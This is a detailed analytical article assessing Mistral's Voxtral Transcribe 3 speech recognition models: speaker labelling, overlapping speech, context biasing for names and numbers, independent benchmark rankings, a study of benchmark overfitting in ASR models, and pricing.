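pyannoteAI's Orchestrator combines its diarization with a speech recognition model, so its score depends on both. The chart doesn't name the speech recognition model, and a better one might have closed the gap. The result therefore doesn't show that writing speaker labels along with the words works better than the older pipeline. It does show that one Voxtral model can match a specialist system with several parts, which is simpler for a customer to run.

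Small and Mini are even closer, only 0.2 points apart. On the read sentences of FLEURS, Small led by half a point. If Small also recognises slightly more words in meetings, Mini must be at least as good at labelling speakers. On this evidence, anyone who mainly wants speaker labels has little reason to choose the larger model.

Gemini's rate here is twice Mini's, which is surprising because the two tied on FLEURS when Mistral specified the language. The most likely explanation is poor speaker labels, though Gemini may also have left out parts of the longer recordings.

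Mistral used 30-minute versions of the AMI and AISHELL-4 meetings so that all the rival services could process them. The results therefore don't show how well Voxtral keeps track of speakers over a full hour, the longest recording Mini accepts. A single mistake can add many errors to the score. Suppose four people speak 4,500 words in half an hour, and one of them, who speaks 900, gets a new label after the first 450. The other 450 count as deletions under the old label and again as insertions under the new one, which adds 20 points to the cpWER even if every word is correct. A longer meeting gives the model more chances to make this mistake, especially when someone returns after a long silence.

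The tests also cover at most a few of Voxtral's 53 languages. Voices differ in similar ways across languages, so the speaker labels may well stay accurate in the others, but the model also uses wording to identify speakers, and that might not work as well. A company that records meetings in Polish or Tamil would need to test this separately.

### Why the rates are so much higher than on FLEURS

Small's 18.4% is about four and a half times its error rate on FLEURS, partly because each mislabelled word counts twice. By the rough formula above, if Small gets 10% of the words wrong in these recordings, it attributes about 4% to the wrong speaker. Even if it recognised every word correctly, it would be mislabelling only about 9%.

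The recordings, especially those from distant microphones, are also much harder to transcribe than read sentences. In the CHiME-6 tests, Watanabe and colleagues' system got 51.3% of the words wrong even when they told it who spoke when and used their best method for cleaning up the audio. With a simpler cleanup method, the rate was 61.2%, and it rose to 77.9% when the system also had to work out who spoke when. Speaker errors therefore added almost 17 points, but most of the errors occurred even when the system was told who was speaking.

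Speech recognition has improved a great deal since 2020, but distant microphones still cause many errors. Oexle and colleagues say that every company's system typically has a cpWER in the 30s on full-length recordings of this kind. Mistral's average also includes headset recordings and phone calls, where the microphone is close to the speaker's mouth. Voxtral's error rate could easily be higher than 18% in a meeting recorded by one laptop at the end of the table.

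Casual speech probably matters as much as the number of speakers. LibriCSS is a test set that imitates meetings by playing audiobook recordings through loudspeakers in a room, some at the same time. *Once more Diarization* describes it as comparatively easy and reports a best word error rate of 3.22% on it. Systems still made many errors on recordings of real dinner parties.

### When people talk at once

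A single microphone records overlapping voices as one combined signal. According to pyannoteAI, a transcription model may then follow one voice and drop the other, blend the two, or produce plausible text that nobody said. Overlapping speech makes up 9.3% of pyannoteAI's benchmark, which has about 67 hours of audio from ten kinds of setting.

A system that allows only one speaker at a time will miss someone whenever two people talk at once. Suppose a meeting has 60 minutes of talk, and two people speak at once for six of them. The total speaking time is 66 minutes, and the system must miss at least six, so its DER can't be lower than 9.1%. *Target-Speaker Voice Activity Detection* (2020) uses the amount of overlap in the CHiME-6 recordings to calculate this kind of minimum for systems that cluster voices.

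When Mistral released Voxtral Transcribe 2 in February, it warned that the model usually transcribes only one of the speakers when voices overlap. In the meeting above, that would leave out about one word in 11 and add nine points to the cpWER, which may account for some of version 2's 30.9%.

Version 3 may handle overlapping speech better, but the October results don't show whether it does, because they combine all kinds of error in one figure. The output format seems to allow for overlap. Each stretch of talk has its own start and end time, so the model could write one person's sentence and then another's with times that overlap. The hard part is recognising both people's words in the combined sound. In its current documentation, Mistral still directs developers to guidance on what overlapping speech means for their products.

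Customers can avoid much of the problem by recording each person separately. Many phone systems can save the caller and the agent as two audio tracks, which Voxtral can transcribe separately. The speaker labels are then correct, and neither voice covers the other. For a meeting recorded with one microphone, the best check is to transcribe a few minutes of people talking over each other and see whose words are missing.

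## How does it handle names, numbers and specialist terms?

Customers can give Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 and Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 a list of names and terms likely to appear in the audio, which helps with words that the models would otherwise misspell. A list helps much less with phone and account numbers. Small is probably better than Mini at transcribing the names of drugs, places and famous people because its text model contains more information about the world.

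### One wrong word in 2,000

A model that doesn't recognize a drug name may write a different real one. AssemblyAI gives the example of Humira, an arthritis drug, transcribed as "Humalog", which is insulin. If a doctor tells a patient to stay on Humira and this is the only error in a 2,000-word transcript, the word error rate, the standard measure of accuracy, is 1 / 2,000, or 0.05%. A transcript whose only errors are 40 missing uses of "the" has a rate of 2%, which is 40 times higher, but it is safer to put in the patient's file.

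"Humalog" is a real drug name, so a reader is likely to miss the mistake unless they know what the patient takes. They would probably notice a nonsense word and check the recording.

One remedy is to score only the words that matter. AssemblyAI describes one such measure for medicine, the Missed Entity Rate, which covers drugs, dosages, conditions, procedures, anatomy and negations. Negations matter because missing one word can turn "no chest pain" into "chest pain".

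### Voice Code Bench

The day after Mistral's December post, the public Open ASR Leaderboard added Voice Code Bench, a workplace-speech test built by the company Besimple AI. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes 300 English clips recorded by people, with 1,482 marked values such as phone numbers, file paths and command-line flags (the options typed after a command). The test's main score, entity match, is the share of those values that someone could recover from the transcript.

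| Model | Word error rate | Entity match | Values lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 (OpenAI) | near 10% | 87.31% | 188 |
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 (NVIDIA) | near 10% | 78.81% | 314 |

The last column can be calculated from the percentages. Parakeet lost 126 more values than Whisper, although their word error rates on the same recordings were nearly equal.

Each clip contains about five values, and a user often needs all of them. If errors fell at random, Whisper would get every value right in about half the clips and Parakeet in just under a third. Errors tend to cluster in difficult recordings, so the real shares of fully correct clips are probably higher.

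Zhong and Bezzam's announcement gives scores for only these two models and does not mention Voxtral. The recordings and scoring code are public, so a customer can test Voxtral with them. The leaderboard's English short-form results show which other models have scores.

A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, checks whether each value can be recovered from the transcript. It accepts the flag `--dry-run` in that form or spelled out unambiguously, as in "dash dash dry run". This is a fair test of speech recognition, because either form shows that the transcription model recognized the words correctly. But a program can't run the spelled-out version as a command, so a high entity match doesn't guarantee that other software can use the transcript directly.

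### Giving the model a list

Context biasing means giving the model names, terms or background text along with the recording. Version 3 processes this text before it writes the transcript, so the customer doesn't have to retrain the model.

Mistral's own sample has one term and one sentence: `context_bias=["Mistral", "Voxtral 3 is a transcription model"]`. A clinic could send a request like this:

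```python
transcription = client.audio.transcriptions.complete(
    model="voxtral-mini-transcribe-3",
    file={"file_name": "call.mp3", "content": audio},
    language="en",
    context_bias=[
        "Humira",
        "Kathryn Reid",
        "A rheumatology clinic calls a patient about her injections",
    ],
)
```

This invented example shows the effect the clinic would hope for:

| | Text |
|---|---|
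| Without the list | Catherine Reed should stay on Humalog. |
| With the list | Kathryn Reid should stay on Humira. |

A better model could tell "Humira" from "Humalog" by sound, because the words end differently. But "Kathryn Reid" and "Catherine Reed" sound the same, so no model can choose between them from the recording alone, and the list supplies the missing spelling.

The sentence about the clinic contains neither name, but it might still help the model, because an arthritis drug is more likely than insulin to come up in a call about rheumatology.

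A list of spellings helps less when words aren't pronounced the way they're spelled. The model has to connect "Siobhan" with the sound "shi-vawn", or "SQL" with "sequel". Its training data probably included both, but it won't have included a company's private acronym that staff pronounce in their own way. Mistral offers custom pronunciations only for generated speech, and recommends context biasing when a transcript has the wrong spelling.

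### What changed from version 2

Version 2 accepted up to 100 words or phrases. Mistral optimized the feature for English and called it experimental in other languages. In its sample request, Mistral joined the words of a phrase with underscores, as in `farewell_address`.

Version 3 also accepts free text, with ordinary spaces. Mistral's overview gives no maximum number of terms for Mini, but the list shares a context of 65,536 tokens with the audio. An hour of audio leaves about 20,500 tokens, and an English transcript needs roughly 12,000 of them. The remaining 8,500 or so could hold about 2,000 names at four tokens each, though a list that long would probably do more harm than good.

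The version 2 sample is a poor demonstration of the benefit of a list. It transcribes Barack Obama's farewell message with a list of 17 entries, including "Chicago", "Joplin" and "Charleston", but the same page shows a transcript made without a list in which all three names are already correct. Other entries, such as "democracy" and "refugees", are common words that a modern model should rarely get wrong. A more useful list would contain only the terms the model gets wrong without it.

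In its October announcement, Mistral promises context biasing for "both models", meaning Small and Mini. The current overview lists custom vocabulary beside Mini but not beside the realtime model. A developer who wants a live voice agent to recognize customers' names should therefore check that the realtime model accepts a custom vocabulary list.

### When a list adds words nobody said

A list makes the model more willing to write the listed terms, including when the speaker said something else. The reason is easiest to see by splitting the model's decision into two parts:

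P(words | audio, list) ∝ P(audio | words) × P(words | list)

The first part is how well the words fit the sound, and the second is how likely the words are without the audio. The decoder doesn't calculate the two separately, but it has to balance both kinds of evidence.

Suppose the choice is between "Voxtral" and "vocal track". Without a list, "vocal track" might be 1,000 times as likely as a product name the model has rarely seen. Listing "Voxtral" might cut that to five times. The table gives the odds of "Voxtral" against "vocal track", using invented numbers:

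| What the speaker said | Odds from the sound | Odds before hearing it | Combined odds | Model writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Voxtral", no list | 20 to 1 | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 50 | vocal track (wrong) |
| "Voxtral", with list | 20 to 1 | 1 to 5 | 4 to 1 | Voxtral |
| "vocal track" on a bad line, no list | 6 to 1 | 1 to 1,000 | 6 to 1,000 | vocal track |
| "vocal track" on a bad line, with list | 6 to 1 | 1 to 5 | 6 to 5 | Voxtral (wrong) |

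In the last two rows, noise on the line makes "vocal track" sound more like "Voxtral". The model's word probabilities correct for the noise without the list, but no longer do once the list is added.

Training can reduce this problem but not remove it. Mistral presumably trained the model on some lists containing terms that nobody says in the recording, because otherwise the model could have learned that every listed term must appear in the transcript.

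Testers measure the two sides of the trade-off with recall and precision. Recall is the share of spoken terms that the model writes correctly, and precision is the share of written terms that somebody actually said. The F-score combines them:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose customers mention a company's products 100 times in a set of calls, and the company tries three settings:

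| List | Correct | Inserted wrongly | Recall | Precision | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 2 | 70% | 97% | 81% |
| The 50 products customers ask about | 92 | 5 | 92% | 95% | 93% |
| The full catalogue of 5,000 | 94 | 40 | 94% | 70% | 80% |

These numbers are also invented, but they show why recall alone can mislead. The full catalogue has the best recall and the worst F-score. Mistral describes context biasing as a way to improve recall, and its December post presents results for keyphrases and for free text. Any such results are more informative if the score also penalizes wrong insertions.

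Another weakness of long lists is that they can include similar names. If a hospital lists every drug it stocks, both "Humira" and "Humalog" become more likely, and the choice between them is as hard as before. A list of only the drugs the patient takes would separate them. But if the doctor switches the patient to a similar-sounding drug, the model may write the old one. That error would be particularly hard to spot because the old drug is already in the patient's notes.

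Many companies could automatically build a short list for each recording, for example from the names on a meeting invitation. For large catalogues, researchers have developed retrieval methods, in which a first program finds the entries that resemble something in the audio and passes only those to the speech model. Either way, the company should test the list on some recordings in which nobody says the listed terms, to see how often the model inserts them.

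### Why a larger text model helps with names

Mistral found that starting from a larger text backbone improved transcription of the names of medications, places and well-known people. This fits the two-part formula above, because a text model trained on more text is better at predicting which words belong together, and it doesn't need a list to do so.

For example, Obama says in his message that he has "seen communities like Joplin rebuild from disaster". A tornado destroyed much of Joplin, Missouri, in 2011. A model that has learned this can use "rebuild" and "disaster" as clues to "Joplin" when the name is unclear, instead of relying on the sound alone. Similarly, a model that associates amiodarone with irregular heartbeats is more likely to recognize the word in a cardiologist's dictation.

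Small should handle names and specialist terms better than Mini because its backbone is far larger. Their average error rates on FLEURS, 4.0% for Small and 4.5% for Mini with the language specified, are weak evidence of how much better. If such terms made up 5% of the words and accounted for the whole half-point gap, Small would be ten percentage points more accurate on them. The gap could also come from ordinary words, in which case Small would have no special advantage with names.

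World knowledge doesn't help with names missing from the training data, such as a new drug or most of a company's customers. It can even cause errors, since a model trained on a lot of text about John Lennon may write his name when the caller is Jon Lennan. For private names, Mini with a short list of them may well work better than Small without one, and comparing the two on a few recordings takes little effort.

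### Numbers need a different kind of check

In Mistral's staged call, the patient first gives her reference number as 4402 and then corrects it to 4420 1187. Both begin with plausible digits, and training on more text wouldn't teach a model which is more likely. *Custom vocabulary and context biasing*, a guide from the transcription company Soniox, says that giving a model a vocabulary list "barely" helps with phone numbers and IDs, because the difficulty is in formatting digits and symbols rather than recognizing rare words. A caller might read 4420 as "four four two zero", "double four twenty" or "forty-four twenty", and the model has to write each as 4420.

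Small error rates also add up over a long number. If a model gets each digit right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets an eight-digit reference number entirely right 92% of the time (0.99⁸), so about one in 13 would contain an error.

The word error rate for such a mistake depends on how the transcript spaces the digits. One wrong digit counts as one error in two words in "4420 1187" and one in eight in "4 4 2 0 1 1 8 7", though the clinic can't find the letter in either case.

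The surest protection against a wrong digit is a check outside the transcription model. A voice agent can read the number back and ask the caller to confirm it. Bank card numbers and IBANs include check digits, which let software detect any single wrong digit, and a company can add a check digit to its own reference numbers. Software with access to a list of valid numbers can also look for a match before it acts, but a lookup alone is weaker protection because a wrong digit may produce another customer's number.

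## Do outside tests support the claim of state of the art?

Outside tests only partly support the claim. In independent tests on English recordings, Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 ranks among the most accurate systems on the market, but others score better. Mistral's live model is further from first place. The main outside test does not cover the other 52 languages.

That test comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models by using them as a paying customer would. It publishes one ranking for recordings and another for live speech.

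### How Artificial Analysis tests

The firm sends about eight hours of English audio to each provider's public interface and scores the transcripts that come back. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* lists three sets of recordings:

| Set | Kind of speech | Recordings | Length | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-AgentTalk | Speech directed at voice agents, and similar uses | 469 | 250 minutes | 50% |
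| VoxPopuli-Cleaned-AA | European Parliament | 628 | 119 minutes | 25% |
| Earnings22-Cleaned-AA | Company earnings calls | 6 | 115 minutes | 25% |

The two smaller sets are public. Artificial Analysis keeps all but a few samples of AA-AgentTalk private, or "held out", so that developers can't train on it.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-WER v2.0* (2026) describes how the firm collected the recordings that make up half of its index. Participants from 17 accent groups read scripted prompts into their own devices, nearly half of them using a laptop's built-in microphone. About 30% of the recordings have background noise, and in a quarter the speaker was following instructions to talk in a certain way, such as quickly, quietly or as if tired. Staff kept 469 of roughly 1,300 recordings and checked every transcript. In one sample, a caller gives an account number as "A A C, excuse me, A C C nine nine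 five two seven", the same kind of slip as in Mistral's staged call. But the caller is reading the slip from a script, so this half of the index, like FLEURS, tests models on speech read aloud.

Within each set, longer recordings count for more. The firm then combines the three error rates:

index = 0.5 × AgentTalk + 0.25 × VoxPopuli + 0.25 × Earnings22

In February, Scribe v2 from ElevenLabs scored 1.6%, 1.8% and 4.1% on the three sets, so its index was

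0.5 × 1.6% + 0.25 × 1.8% + 0.25 × 4.1% = 0.8% + 0.45% + 1.025% = 2.275%

or 2.3% after rounding. Earnings calls have a quarter of the weight, but they produced 45% of this score because they are the hardest to transcribe. Six recordings therefore have a lot of influence on the ranking.

Testing through public interfaces measures the whole service as well as the model. Several companies host the same model, Whisper large-v3, yet Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* gives it an error rate of 4.1% at one host and 10.1% at another. The companies may split long recordings differently or run the model with different settings. Customers can get the Voxtral 3 models only from Mistral, so the service's score is the one that matters to them.

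### Results for recordings

In October, Artificial Analysis ranked Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 third, with an error rate of 2.1%. Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 came fifth at 2.2%, level with Scribe v2 and just ahead of SpaceXAI's Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0, at 2.3%.

The latest ranking, from late November, has the same scores for all four systems but a different top of the table:

| Place | System | Error rate | In Mistral's FLEURS comparison? |
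|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview (Alibaba) | 1.7% | No |
| 2 | Scribe v3 (ElevenLabs) | 1.9% | No |
| 3= | MAI-Transcribe-2 (Microsoft) | 2.0% | Yes |
| 3= | Xing-Audio4.0-ASR-Preview (China Telecom) | 2.0% | No |
| 5= | Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 | 2.1% | Yes |
| 5= | Zoom Scribe V2.1 Pro | 2.1% | No |
| 7= | Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 | 2.2% | Yes |
| 7= | Scribe v2 (ElevenLabs) | 2.2% | Yes |
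| 9 | Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0 (SpaceXAI) | 2.3% | No |

A model can lose a high rank within months. Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe entered the ranking in fifth place on 26 August with an error rate of 2.6%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Google Gemini 3.5 Transcribe lands #5 on AA-WER* (2026). Three months later, it had fallen to 13th with the same error rate.

StepAudio 3 ASR, from the Chinese start-up StepFun, went straight to first place on 22 September at 1.7%, down from 4.7% for its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026). It was presumably one of the two systems ahead of Voxtral Small in October. By late November Artificial Analysis gave it 2.5%, behind both Voxtral models. Artificial Analysis's version history lists no change to the test after May, so either StepFun altered its service or Artificial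 Analysis revised the result. A provider can replace the model behind a public interface at any time, and any score on this index, including Mistral's, could change in the same way.

Mistral's progress since its earlier models is much clearer than its exact rank. Voxtral Mini Transcribe 2, from February, has an error rate of 3.6%, and its successor makes about 39% fewer errors. The 2025 Voxtral Small, which was already third in this index in February, now has an error rate of 2.8%, and the new Small makes a quarter fewer errors. Le Recul checked Mistral's announcement against Artificial Analysis's measurements and concluded that the technical progress was real.

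The firm also measures speed. Microsoft's model transcribes an hour of audio in about 11 seconds, Voxtral Mini in 43 and Voxtral Small in 74. The two Chinese systems near the top take three to four minutes. The difference hardly matters for overnight batches, but someone waiting for the transcript of a meeting would notice it.

### What a tenth of a point is worth

A gap of 0.1 percentage points is one word in 1,000. An hour of speech at 150 words a minute has 9,000 words. Microsoft's model would get about 180 of them wrong, Voxtral Small 189 and Voxtral Mini 198, so few readers could tell the transcripts apart by the number of mistakes.

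The test contains roughly 73,000 words, so a difference of 0.1 percentage points in error rate is about 70 errors. One badly transcribed earnings call could account for that many. Even if errors fell at random, a system with a true error rate of 2% could score from about 1.9% to 2.1% on this test. Real errors cluster in difficult recordings, which adds uncertainty, although using the same recordings for every system removes some of it.

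Rounding makes the order even less certain. Scores of 2.1% and 2.2% could be 2.14% and 2.16%, or 2.06% and 2.24%. Artificial Analysis publishes confidence intervals for its diarization index, but its methodology describes none for word error rates. Without them, it is safer to treat everything from Scribe v3 to Grok as one group. Alibaba's lead of 0.4 points over Voxtral Small, or about 36 fewer word errors per hour of speech, is more likely to be real.

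### The streaming test

For live transcription, Artificial Analysis plays the same eight hours of audio to each service in real time, usually in pieces of 20 milliseconds. When a separate program, Silero VAD, detects that the speaker has stopped, Artificial Analysis tells the service to finish. It then measures how long the final transcript takes to arrive and how many errors it has. Most earnings calls in the test are split into segments of about 30 seconds.

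Artificial Analysis also scores the first provisional text that arrives after the speaker stops. In June, most services had similar error rates on the provisional and final texts, according to the firm's *Announcing AA-WER Streaming, our new benchmark measuring streaming Speech to Text models* (2026), but Mistral's earlier Voxtral live model had an error rate of 9.6% on the provisional text and 5.3% on the final one. The model's fixed delay probably explains most of this gap, because it has not yet written the last few words when the speaker stops. A 30-second clip has about 75 words, so three words missing from the end would add four percentage points to the error rate.

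In October, Artificial Analysis tested Voxtral Mini Transcribe Realtime 3 at two delay settings. With a 960-millisecond delay, its final transcripts had an error rate of 3.3%, which ranked sixth of 46 entries. With a 480-millisecond delay, the error rate was 3.6%. The table compares these results with others the firm published during the year.

| Live model | Published | Error rate, final transcript | Wait after speech ends |
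|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming (Microsoft) | October | 2.5% | 0.13 s |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe Realtime 3, 960 ms delay | October | 3.3% | – |
| Ink-2 with its own turn detection (Cartesia) | June | 3.59% | 0.21 s |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe Realtime 3, 480 ms delay | October | 3.6% | – |
| Scribe v2 Realtime (ElevenLabs) | June | 3.64% | 0.14 s |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe Live (Google) | August | 4.0% | 0.40 s |

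The Microsoft figure comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming claims the top speech-to-text accuracy spot* (2026), and the Google figure comes from the same site's August report.

Mistral's previous live model had a 5.2% error rate in the October ranking. The new one makes 31% or 37% fewer errors, depending on the delay, which is a large improvement in eight months. But Microsoft's model makes about a quarter fewer errors than Voxtral does at its 960-millisecond setting. That difference of 0.8 percentage points is too large to be due to rounding.

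The test doesn't cover end-of-turn detection, one of version 3's main additions. Where a service allows it, Artificial Analysis switches off automatic turn detection and sends its own signal instead. This is fair to developers who use a separate detector, but it doesn't show how often Mistral's detector would interrupt a caller who has only paused.

### Why the two rankings differ

On FLEURS, Voxtral Small tied for first and Voxtral Mini beat Scribe v2. On Artificial Analysis's index, a separate test that can rank the models differently, Small is behind four systems and Mini is level with Scribe v2.

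The most obvious difference is that Mistral averaged 45 languages, while Artificial Analysis tests only English, for which every company has plenty of training data. Small's lead over Mini also shrinks from half a point on FLEURS to a tenth of a point in English, so a company that only transcribes English gets very little extra accuracy from Small. Perhaps the larger text model helps most in languages with little recorded speech.

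The two benchmarks also use different kinds of speech. FLEURS consists of encyclopedia sentences, while half of Artificial Analysis's index is about account numbers, bookings and instructions to software. A model that does well on one may therefore not do well on the other.

Measured error rates also depend on the accuracy of the transcripts used for scoring. When Artificial Analysis corrected the official transcripts of its two public sets, error rates fell by an average of 3.5 points on VoxPopuli and 5.6 points on Earnings22. Those drops are larger than the total error rate of any leading system today. The 2025 Voxtral Small improved more than most, by 4.6 and 6.4 points, because words it had transcribed as spoken had been counted as errors where the official transcripts were wrong.

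Artificial Analysis also uses its own rules for spelling and format. It treats "Mateo" and "Matteo" as the same name, which is reasonable when you can't tell the spelling from the audio, but it means that a model that guesses the right spelling scores no higher than one that doesn't. It is stricter about codes such as "F-150" and "W-2", where a missing character changes the meaning.

Finally, Mistral's model "ties for first" among only seven systems, and that comparison leaves out some of the rivals in Artificial Analysis's ranking. Of the four systems ranked above Voxtral Small in late November, Mistral included only Microsoft's. Its December post used Scribe v2, although Scribe v3 was already in Artificial Analysis's ranking a week earlier. Some of the missing systems may not support all 45 languages, and Mistral probably ran its tests before others came out.

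### Models that recognise the test

Another weakness of public test sets is that models may learn the tests themselves as well as how to transcribe speech. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, August 2026) examined 11 downloadable speech models for this problem. The researchers work at Hume AI, a voice technology company, and wrote a shorter account of the study with Hugging Face, which hosts the Open ASR Leaderboard.

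Researchers looked for cases where a model could only match the official transcript by ignoring the audio. VoxPopuli has many because its transcripts contain so many mistakes. In one clip, a speaker says "Thank you, Mr President", but the official transcript has only "Mr President". An accurate transcription would include "Thank you", but six of the 11 models left it out.

To find such mistakes, the researchers took four models that transcribe sounds faithfully and flagged every place where all four produced the same words and those words differed from the official transcript. This gave 1,113 mistakes in 745 clips, affecting about 3% of all words. Human annotators had independently marked 93% of them. When testing one of these four models, the researchers used only the other three to judge it.

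The six models with the best scores on VoxPopuli, from 5.4% to 5.8%, also reproduced the most mistakes. They reproduced between 18% and 30% of them, while no model with a score of 6.5% or worse reproduced more than 10%. By a rough calculation, if mistakes affect 3% of words, a model that reproduces 30% of them instead of 4% scores about 0.8 points better, which is as large as the gap between the two groups.

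In a second test, the researchers silenced a number in the recording and checked whether the model wrote it anyway. On LibriSpeech, a public set of audiobooks, some of the strongest models supplied the missing number in 30% to 40% of cases. Some numbers are easy to guess from the sentence, so the researchers also calculated how much the remaining audio helped:

audio lift = [ log P(number | audio with the number silenced) − log P(number | complete silence) ] / characters in the number

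A lift above zero means that the rest of the recording made the correct number more likely. For Cohere's model, the average lift on VoxPopuli was 1.52 per character, which multiplies the probability of a four-character number by more than 400. When a generic synthetic voice read the same sentences, the lift fell to 0.54, which multiplies that probability by about nine. The words were the same, so the voice or the sound of the room must have helped the model find the correct number.

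The third test used alternative spellings that sound identical. VoxPopuli's transcripts have "Mr" and LibriSpeech's have "Mister", and six models matched the transcript's spelling more often than expected by chance. Eight did the same with "anyone" and "any one", which both occur within LibriSpeech.

Only a narrow set of conditions seems to trigger this behavior. Synthetic copies of the original speakers' voices often triggered it, but new recordings from the European Parliament triggered it much less in most of the affected models. Adding eight seconds of ordinary conversation to the end of a clip cut Cohere's rate of copied mistakes from 30% to 6%. Microsoft's Phi-4, however, repeated 19% of mistakes on both the old and new recordings, so it may have learned the habits of parliamentary transcribers in general.

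Lebryk and colleagues don't know how the models came to do this. The cause could be leaked test data, or developers repeatedly choosing whichever version scored best. Overlap between speakers in the training and test sets doesn't explain it, since the models copied 22% of mistakes for speakers who could have been in their training data and 26% for the rest.

The 2025 Voxtral Mini did well on these tests. It wrote "Thank you" and repeated only 4% of the mistakes, and the audio around a silenced number did not improve its results. This is only mildly reassuring, because Voxtral 3 was not among the 11 models tested and Mistral has since changed both the training recipe and the text model inside. The test of copied mistakes needs only transcripts, so anyone with access to Mistral's service could run it on the new models. *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, by Lebryk, Bezzam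 and Baird, reports that the Open ASR Leaderboard now has a "Benchmark fitting" tab with this measure and the spelling test.

The researchers recommend using held-out recordings to choose a model. Hume AI publishes a benchmark of this kind and so stands to benefit from the advice, but the results support it. For Voxtral 3, Mistral's FLEURS and diarization tests use only public sets, while half of Artificial Analysis's index is held out. With the cleaned VoxPopuli transcripts, models also no longer gain points for copying errors in the originals, since a model that drops "Thank you" now loses points.

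To test a service, Artificial Analysis has to send it the held-out recordings, so a company that wanted to cheat could keep them. It would still not have the correct transcripts, and there is no sign that any company has tried this.

### Mistral's claims one by one

For transcription of English recordings, Mistral's claim holds only if "state of the art" means among the best, rather than the best so far. Voxtral Small ranked third when Mistral made the claim in October and joint fifth by the time Mistral repeated it in December.

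The claim could be true in the stricter sense across many languages, but it depends on the tie for first place in Mistral's own FLEURS test. The English results make a high rank in other languages more believable, since a model tuned mainly to FLEURS would probably have dropped further on private recordings. However, they don't measure how well Voxtral transcribes languages such as Telugu or Estonian.

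Another weakness in Mistral's evidence on speaker labels is that two of its five test sets come from the AMI meetings. In February, Artificial Analysis dropped the distant-microphone version of AMI from its own index because the transcripts had too many errors to correct without many judgment calls. Such errors directly affect cpWER, possibly by different amounts for different systems, so they could account for Small's 0.6-point lead over pyannoteAI.

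Artificial Analysis's new diarization index offers a more independent check. It covers 97 English conversations of two to eight people, most of them private, and counts the share of words that a system fails to place under the right speaker:

WDER = (words under the wrong speaker + words where the system has nobody speaking) / words scored

Unlike cpWER, this metric ignores misheard words and counts each misplaced word once. In the earlier example of Anna and Ben, it would give 15%, against a cpWER of 30%. The firm gives equal weight to the results for two speakers, three to four, and five to eight when it averages them, so poor results with larger groups show in a system's average.

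The claim is hardest to defend for live speech. Voxtral placed sixth of 46 with an error rate of 3.3%, which is a good result and will be accurate enough for many voice agents, but the best live model, Microsoft's, was clearly ahead at 2.5%. Microsoft had reached that rate nearly three weeks before Mistral described its "state-of-the-art speech models" in October as designed for real-time conversations.

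Outside tests better support a more modest claim Mistral made in December, that Mini's results are strong for a model in the same size class as Whisper. On Artificial Analysis's index, Mini makes slightly more than half as many errors as the best hosted version of Whisper large-v3. Other small models whose size is public are also well behind Mini, with error rates of 4.3% for NVIDIA's Canary Qwen 2.5B and 4.5% for its Parakeet TDT 0.6B V3. Most of the systems that match or beat Mini come from companies that don't publish a parameter count, so some of them may be just as small.

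## What does it cost, who can run it, and where does the audio go?

Transcribing 1,000 hours of recordings with Voxtral Transcribe 3 costs between $180 and $240, and transcribing the same amount of live speech costs $480. Nobody can download the three models, so the audio goes to Mistral's servers unless a customer negotiates a private installation. Mistral normally keeps submitted data for 30 days. It offers some customers immediate deletion, but not for models in public preview, as all three were at launch.

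### Prices

KIberblick and Le Recul give the same launch prices: $0.004 a minute for Small, $0.0035 for Mini and $0.008 for the realtime model. A Mistral post in December listed Mini at $0.003. That could be a price cut, or the post may have repeated version 2's price by mistake, since Mistral's *Pricing* listed version 2 at $0.003 in late August. Until a bill confirms the lower price, $0.0035 is the safer figure for budgeting.

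The table also includes two of Mistral's 2025 models as sold by DeepInfra, which runs other developers' open models for a fee. These prices come from DeepInfra's pages *Voxtral-Mini-3B-2507* and *Voxtral Small 24B 2507*, both from spring 2026.

| Model | Price per minute | 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 | $0.004 | $240 |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3, October price | $0.0035 | $210 |
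| Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3, December price | $0.003 | $180 |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe Realtime 3 | $0.008 | $480 |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe 2 | $0.003 | $180 |
| Voxtral Realtime (version 2) | $0.006 | $360 |
| Voxtral Small (2025), from DeepInfra | $0.003 | $180 |
| Voxtral Mini (2025), from DeepInfra | $0.001 | $60 |

Live transcription costs a third more than in version 2. Mistral's lowest price for transcribing recordings has risen more over time. It started at $0.001 a minute in July 2025, according to The Decoder's *Mistral unveils Voxtral, an open source speech model*.

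Price is a poor reason to choose Mini over Small. At October prices, Small costs $30 more per 1,000 hours. If it makes nine fewer errors per hour of English, as Artificial Analysis's rounded scores suggest, it would make about 9,000 fewer over those 1,000 hours, and correcting that many by hand would cost far more than $30.

A complete voice agent costs much more than transcription alone. Mistral charges $0.04 a minute, or $2,400 per 1,000 hours, for an agent that uses Mistral Small 4, and twice that for one with a larger language model. Le Recul found that ElevenLabs lists the equivalent service at $0.08 a minute. Buying the parts separately can be cheaper. DualMedia's *Voxtral 3* (2026), a guide from a Paris web agency, prices 1,000 four-minute calls at $32 for transcription and $19.50 for generated speech. Mistral's packaged agent would cost $160 for the same calls, but that includes the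 language model. Neither price covers the phone line.

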